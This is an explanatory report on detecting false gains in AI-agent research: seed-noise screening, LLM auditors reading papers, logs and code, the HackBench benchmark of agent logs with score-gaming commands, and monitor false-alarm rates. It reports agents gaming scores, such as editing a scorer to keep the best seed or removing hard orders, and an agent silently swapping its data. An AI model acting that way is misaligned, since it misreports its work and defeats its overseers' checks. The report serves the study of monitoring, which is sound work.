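Running every edit with enough seeds would take too much compute for most searches. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) argues for guiding the search with a noisy score that takes little compute, then using a protected test, which the search cannot influence, to decide what counts as a discovery. The paper compares this to fuzz testing, in which a program runs software on random inputs to find bugs. The fuzzer chooses its next input using a rough measure of progress, the amount of code it has reached, but nobody accepts that measure as proof of a bug.

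An example shows how much this division can save. Suppose an agent tries 1,000 edits, of which 100 improve the score by twice the noise of a single run and the other 900 have no effect. Suppose also that earlier runs have measured the baseline's average score accurately.

| Rule for accepting an edit | Training runs | Working edits accepted | Useless edits accepted | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
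| One run, any gain | 1,000 | 98 | 450 | 18% |
| One run, gain above one noise unit | 1,000 | 84 | 143 | 37% |
| Four runs of every edit, average gain above one unit | 4,000 | 98 | 20 | 83% |
| One run, then four fresh runs if the gain is above one unit | 1,908 | 82 | 3 | 96% |

The two-stage rule uses less than half as many runs as testing every edit four times, and accepts 3 useless edits instead of 20. It misses 16 working edits that the full test would have found, but this is usually a good tradeoff because an agent can easily propose more ideas. The four confirming runs must be fresh. If the researcher included the screening run in the average, any luck in that run would count twice, first in selecting the edit and again in confirming it.

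The number of runs saved depends on the size of the real gains. If the 100 working edits improve the score by only one noise unit, the same screen discards half of them, and confirming an edit as reliably as before takes 16 runs. The search then takes about 4,100 runs and finds 49 working edits. A looser screen that keeps every edit that shows any gain would find 82, but it would take about 9,500 runs because 450 useless edits would also need confirmation. Testing every edit 16 times would take 16,000 runs. How loose to make the screen therefore depends on whether good ideas or computing time is scarcer.

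The example treats the edits as independent, but a hill-climbing agent builds each one on the last. Confirming every edit before continuing slows the search, but without confirmation the agent may spend hours refining a useless change. Jain and Linares let the agent search freely and confirmed only the leading results at the end. This method is simple, but for docking it took 30 runs to measure the noise and reseed two candidates, after a search of only 23 experiments.

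*The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* is a position paper that names the experiments that could prove it wrong. They would test whether a score that takes little compute predicts the protected result, whether a search guided by that score beats trying more ideas at random, and whether the protected test reduces false discoveries. The example above assumes that all three are true. It also accounts only for seed noise, so the gains from the 82 accepted edits could still be specific to the validation items or come from comparison with a badly tuned baseline. The edits would need a final measurement on hidden test data, against a baseline improved by its own search.

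## Can reviewers and automated monitors catch false gains?

Safeguards such as a sealed test set must be in place before the agent starts work. Journal and conference reviewers must judge whether a gain is real after the work is done, usually from the finished paper alone. Luo and colleagues tested how well a language model could find faults at that stage. It did barely better than chance with only the paper, but much better when it could also read the agent's logs and code.

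### The same auditor with more to read

Luo and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Flash could detect the four faults they had been studying, using projects by Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without it. They gave the model either the paper alone or the paper with the project's logs and code.

| Fault | Caught, paper only | False alarms, paper only | Caught, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
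|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Using test data in development | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Reporting only a flattering metric | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Choosing results by test score | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

Overall, the model's answers were right 51% of the time with the paper alone and 74% of the time with the logs and code. Guessing would give 50%. The experiment doesn't show whether the logs or the code helped more, because the model received both together.

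The test's design may have widened the gap. The two systems seldom leaked test data or misused metrics, so Luo and colleagues planted those faults in existing projects. To plant a leak, they added the test set to the training data in the code and changed the logs to match. If they left the paper unchanged, it contained no evidence of the leak. Real leaks can be just as invisible, though, because a paper normally describes the intended data split and the mistake is in the code. A newer model would probably get more out of the logs, but it still couldn't detect a leak from a paper that contains no evidence of it.

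### Faults that leave no trace in a paper

Selection is especially hard to see in a paper. Suppose one team runs a single experiment and reports an accuracy of 91.2%, while another runs 50 and reports only the best, which is also 91.2%. The two papers could be identical, but the second team's log would contain the other 49 runs.

Changes to the data can also be left out of the paper. In one run, Agent Laboratory replaced the supplied data to make training faster, and only the log recorded the change. Uneven tuning is partly visible because a paper has to report the baseline's score, but it may not report how many settings the agent tried for each method.

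Reviewers can find other faults from the text alone. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that noticed a paper reporting the same statistic as 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, called a different paper "technically flawless", but the human expert who read that paper suspected that its authors had either left experiments unfinished or picked out the positive results, and could not tell which.

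Language models often miss even the errors that are visible in a manuscript. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites a test by Son and colleagues in which no model found more than 21.1% of the serious errors in scientific manuscripts. At most 6.1% of the errors that any model reported were on the list of known errors. Access to the code gives models only limited help. In another study that the paper cites, the best models found 46.7% of real mismatches between papers and their code.

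### One command in a million characters

A log contains the evidence that a paper leaves out, but somebody has to find it. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models find such evidence. Its benchmark, HackBench, which Meta released in October 2026, consists of 169 complete logs from agents working on 13 machine learning tasks. The median log has 1.06 million characters, about as many as two novels, and 264 commands, only one of which games the score. That command might, for example, edit the scoring program to keep the best seed's score instead of the average.

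The monitor has to list the exact commands that break the rules. Its precision $P$ is the share of the commands it lists that really are offences, and its recall $R$ is the share of the offences that it lists. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

If a log contains two offending commands and the monitor lists four commands, only one of which is offending, its precision is 25%, its recall is 50% and its F1 is 33%. A monitor that lists every command will have low precision, and one that lists only the most obvious offence will have low recall, so neither can get a high F1.

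Claude Opus 5 had the highest F1, 64.9 out of 100, with a precision of 69.7 and a recall of 72.6. GPT-5.6 Sol's recall was nearly as high, 68.6, but it listed so many innocent commands that its F1 was only 53.0. GLM-5.2 had the lowest F1, 32.3. Opus's F1 is lower than both its precision and its recall because Li and colleagues calculated all three for each log and then averaged them. If a monitor has 100% precision and 50% recall on one log and the reverse on another, its precision and recall both average 75%, but its F1 averages 67%.

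A monitor that correctly suspects a run but points to the wrong command gets zero for that log, even though a person following up the warning might find the cheating. An F1 of 64.9 therefore does not mean that a third of gamed runs would go unnoticed.

Most of the offences are also artificial. Li and colleagues found too few natural cases of the kinds they wanted, so they had GLM-5.2 insert offending commands into 128 logs and adjust the later output to match. The other 41 logs contain real gaming, but GPT-5.6 Sol picked out the candidates, so the benchmark is missing any gaming too subtle for that model to notice. Gaming may therefore be harder to catch in real logs than in these. Real logs can also be longer, and *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) cites a study in which leading models missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity.

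### How often is a warning right?

Every log in HackBench contains gaming, so the benchmark can't measure how often a monitor would flag an honest agent. That rate matters a great deal when gaming is rare.

Suppose agents game the score in 5% of runs, and a monitor catches 80% of those runs but wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. Out of 1,000 runs, 50 are gamed, and the monitor flags 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 clean runs, so only 40 of its 135 warnings, or about 30%, are correct.

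For a given monitor, the value of a warning depends on how common gaming is. The last two rows use the lowest and highest gaming rates that Prasad and colleagues found on the three BaitBench tasks.

| Share of runs that are gamed | Share of warnings that are right | Share of unflagged runs that are gamed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 30% | 1% |
| 16.3% | 61% | 4% |
| 82.5% | 97% | 51% |

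Most warnings are false when gaming is rare, but a run that passes is almost certainly clean. If an easy shortcut exists and most agents take it, nearly every warning is correct, but a pass is only weak evidence that the run is clean.

When gaming is rare, cutting false alarms helps more than catching more gamed runs. If the monitor in the 5% example caught all 50 gamed runs, 34% of its warnings would be right. If it still caught only 40 but wrongly flagged 1% of clean runs instead of 10%, 81% of its warnings would be right. The auditor that Luo and colleagues tested wrongly flagged 30% of sound projects even when it had logs and code, so at a 5% fault rate only 12% of its warnings would be right. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* cites another test, in which language models flagged 17% to 50% of correct statistical scripts.

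Kezendirane found a much lower rate on a small, artificial task. An agent had to match orders to delivery records, and its score was the share of orders on its list that it had marked as complete. It could cheat by removing difficult orders from the list or by marking unfinished ones as complete. An agent that did the work badly could get an equally high score without cheating, and a good monitor should not flag that agent.

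Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught 9 of 14 runs with cheating and flagged 1 of 35 honest failures. At those rates, 54% of its warnings would be correct if 5% of runs involved cheating. But 35 runs are too few to measure the false-alarm rate precisely. The true rate could be anywhere from about 1%, which would make 77% of warnings correct, to 15%, which would make 18% correct.

An ordinary program that checked for the two known tricks caught all 14 cases with one false alarm, a better result than any of the language models achieved. A program like this can't catch a trick it wasn't written to check for. Language models might, but Gemini flagged none of 30 scripted runs in which the agent added extra orders to its list and completed them to raise its score. It usually described the extra orders correctly, then classed the run as unfinished work.

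Automated checks do better on narrow questions. *VeriLoop* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared the tables in seven AI-written showcase papers with the logs and found 25 numbers, across three of the papers, that were either missing from the logs or better than the logged results. The check used ordinary code, which costs almost nothing to run. Salunkhe and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 trace each number an agent reported to the run that produced it. The model's verdicts on whether the agent had reproduced a paper's result matched those of human graders with an F1 of 0.82.

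### What journals and conferences ask for

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the complete logs and code for AI-generated research, and audit them. Ding and colleagues propose a reporting checklist that pairs each disclosure with the failure it would help expose. Few venues required this much by late 2026.

*Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found that 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences had rules on disclosing AI use. The four main publishing societies also had rules, but none of them specified what details authors must give. Of the papers submitted to ICLR 2026, 64% contained a disclosure statement. Authors mostly disclosed using AI to polish text and edit code, but the 109 researchers surveyed cared more about AI's role in designing the research.

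ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* for 2027 comes closer to what those researchers wanted. Authors must include a section on AI use and say whether AI helped propose hypotheses, design experiments, implement methods or interpret results. The policy recommends, but does not require, disclosing that AI suggested the experimental parameters, although many false gains begin with tuning, and it neither requires nor recommends disclosing an agent's logs.

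Venues for AI-written papers ask for more. CAISc's *Call For Papers* (2026) requires a checklist documenting the models, their autonomy and "related AI use artifacts", which could include logs, and also asks where people intervened. Agents4Science had an agent audit each submitted codebase, and its *Paper Submissions* page has a column for the result beside the reviews. Among general journals, *Science* requires authors to disclose their full prompts, according to Kennesaw State University's *AI Disclosure Requirements in Research and Publishing*. Prompts don't show how many experiments the agent ran before one succeeded.

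A common standard is still some way off. The draft standard in the International Science Council's *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (2026) covers only articles, leaving code and data for later because agreement on articles alone is difficult. At AI-Native Academia (2026), a workshop on 12 and 13 December, the programme chairs of several large conferences are due to discuss how to redesign their venues.

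### Cost, volume and confidentiality

Reviewers are already short of time. NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference, received over 21,000 papers in 2025, according to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026). If each had come with a single log of HackBench's median length, the logs would have totaled about 22 billion characters. ICLR does not even require its reviewers to read a paper's appendix.

Automated monitors could do the reading, but people would have to check the warnings. If agents had produced all 21,000 papers and gamed 5% of them, the monitor in the example above would flag 2,835 papers, 1,995 of them wrongly. A conference could reduce this work by auditing only a random sample or the papers it was about to accept. Random audits would still give authors a reason to check their own logs before submitting.

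*Position* (2026), a paper on making published results easier to verify, argues that reviewers probably could not check whether code matches a paper, because of the work and computing required, and that venues would find it hard to override authors' reasons for withholding code. It suggests using a server to run the code and write a report, and a language model to look for shortcuts such as answers written into the program. This would save reviewers' time, but the conference would have to pay for the computing.

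Confidentiality is a harder problem for companies, because a log can reveal failed ideas, plans for later papers and proprietary code. *Position* warns that code could leak through requests to a language model. Conferences already restrict how reviewers use these models on unpublished papers. ICML's *LLM Policy*, for example, lets some reviewers give a submission to a language model, but only if the model complies with privacy rules. A venue could run a monitor on its own machines, though authors would still have to trust the venue with their files.

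Reviewers would have to trust the logs. Luo and colleagues planted faults by editing logs, and a dishonest author could hide faults the same way. A log held by an independent service would be harder to alter, but it would still miss any experiment the author ran elsewhere.

### Why a clean log is not enough

Even a complete and genuine log can't always show whether a gain is real. Suppose an agent obeys every rule, tries a hundred edits, runs each one once, and reports that the best improved the score by 0.003 bits per byte. A monitor that looks for broken rules will correctly find none, but the gain may still be false.

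A reader can see from the log that a hundred edits competed. If the noise in a single run is 0.001, the best of a hundred useless edits would lead by about 0.0025 on average, so the reported gain could easily be luck. But a real improvement of the same size could leave the same log. Telling the two apart requires training the baseline and the winning version again with fresh seeds. Two new runs of each would usually be enough to detect a true gain of 0.003, according to the earlier formula for choosing the number of seeds. These four runs take 20 minutes on the original autoresearch set-up.

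But a re-run can miss broken rules, because a program that contains the test answers will score just as well every time. Some audits therefore check the code as well as re-running it. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares a paper's claims with its code and then runs the relevant experiments. The audit in *ScientistOne* (2026) scores the submitted solution again, allows for noise in the scoring, and has language models read the code for violations.

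Scoring the same solution again confirms that the paper reported its result correctly, but a trained model that scored well because of a lucky seed would still pass this check. Retraining the model with new seeds would reveal the lucky seed, but not an overused test set or a badly tuned baseline.
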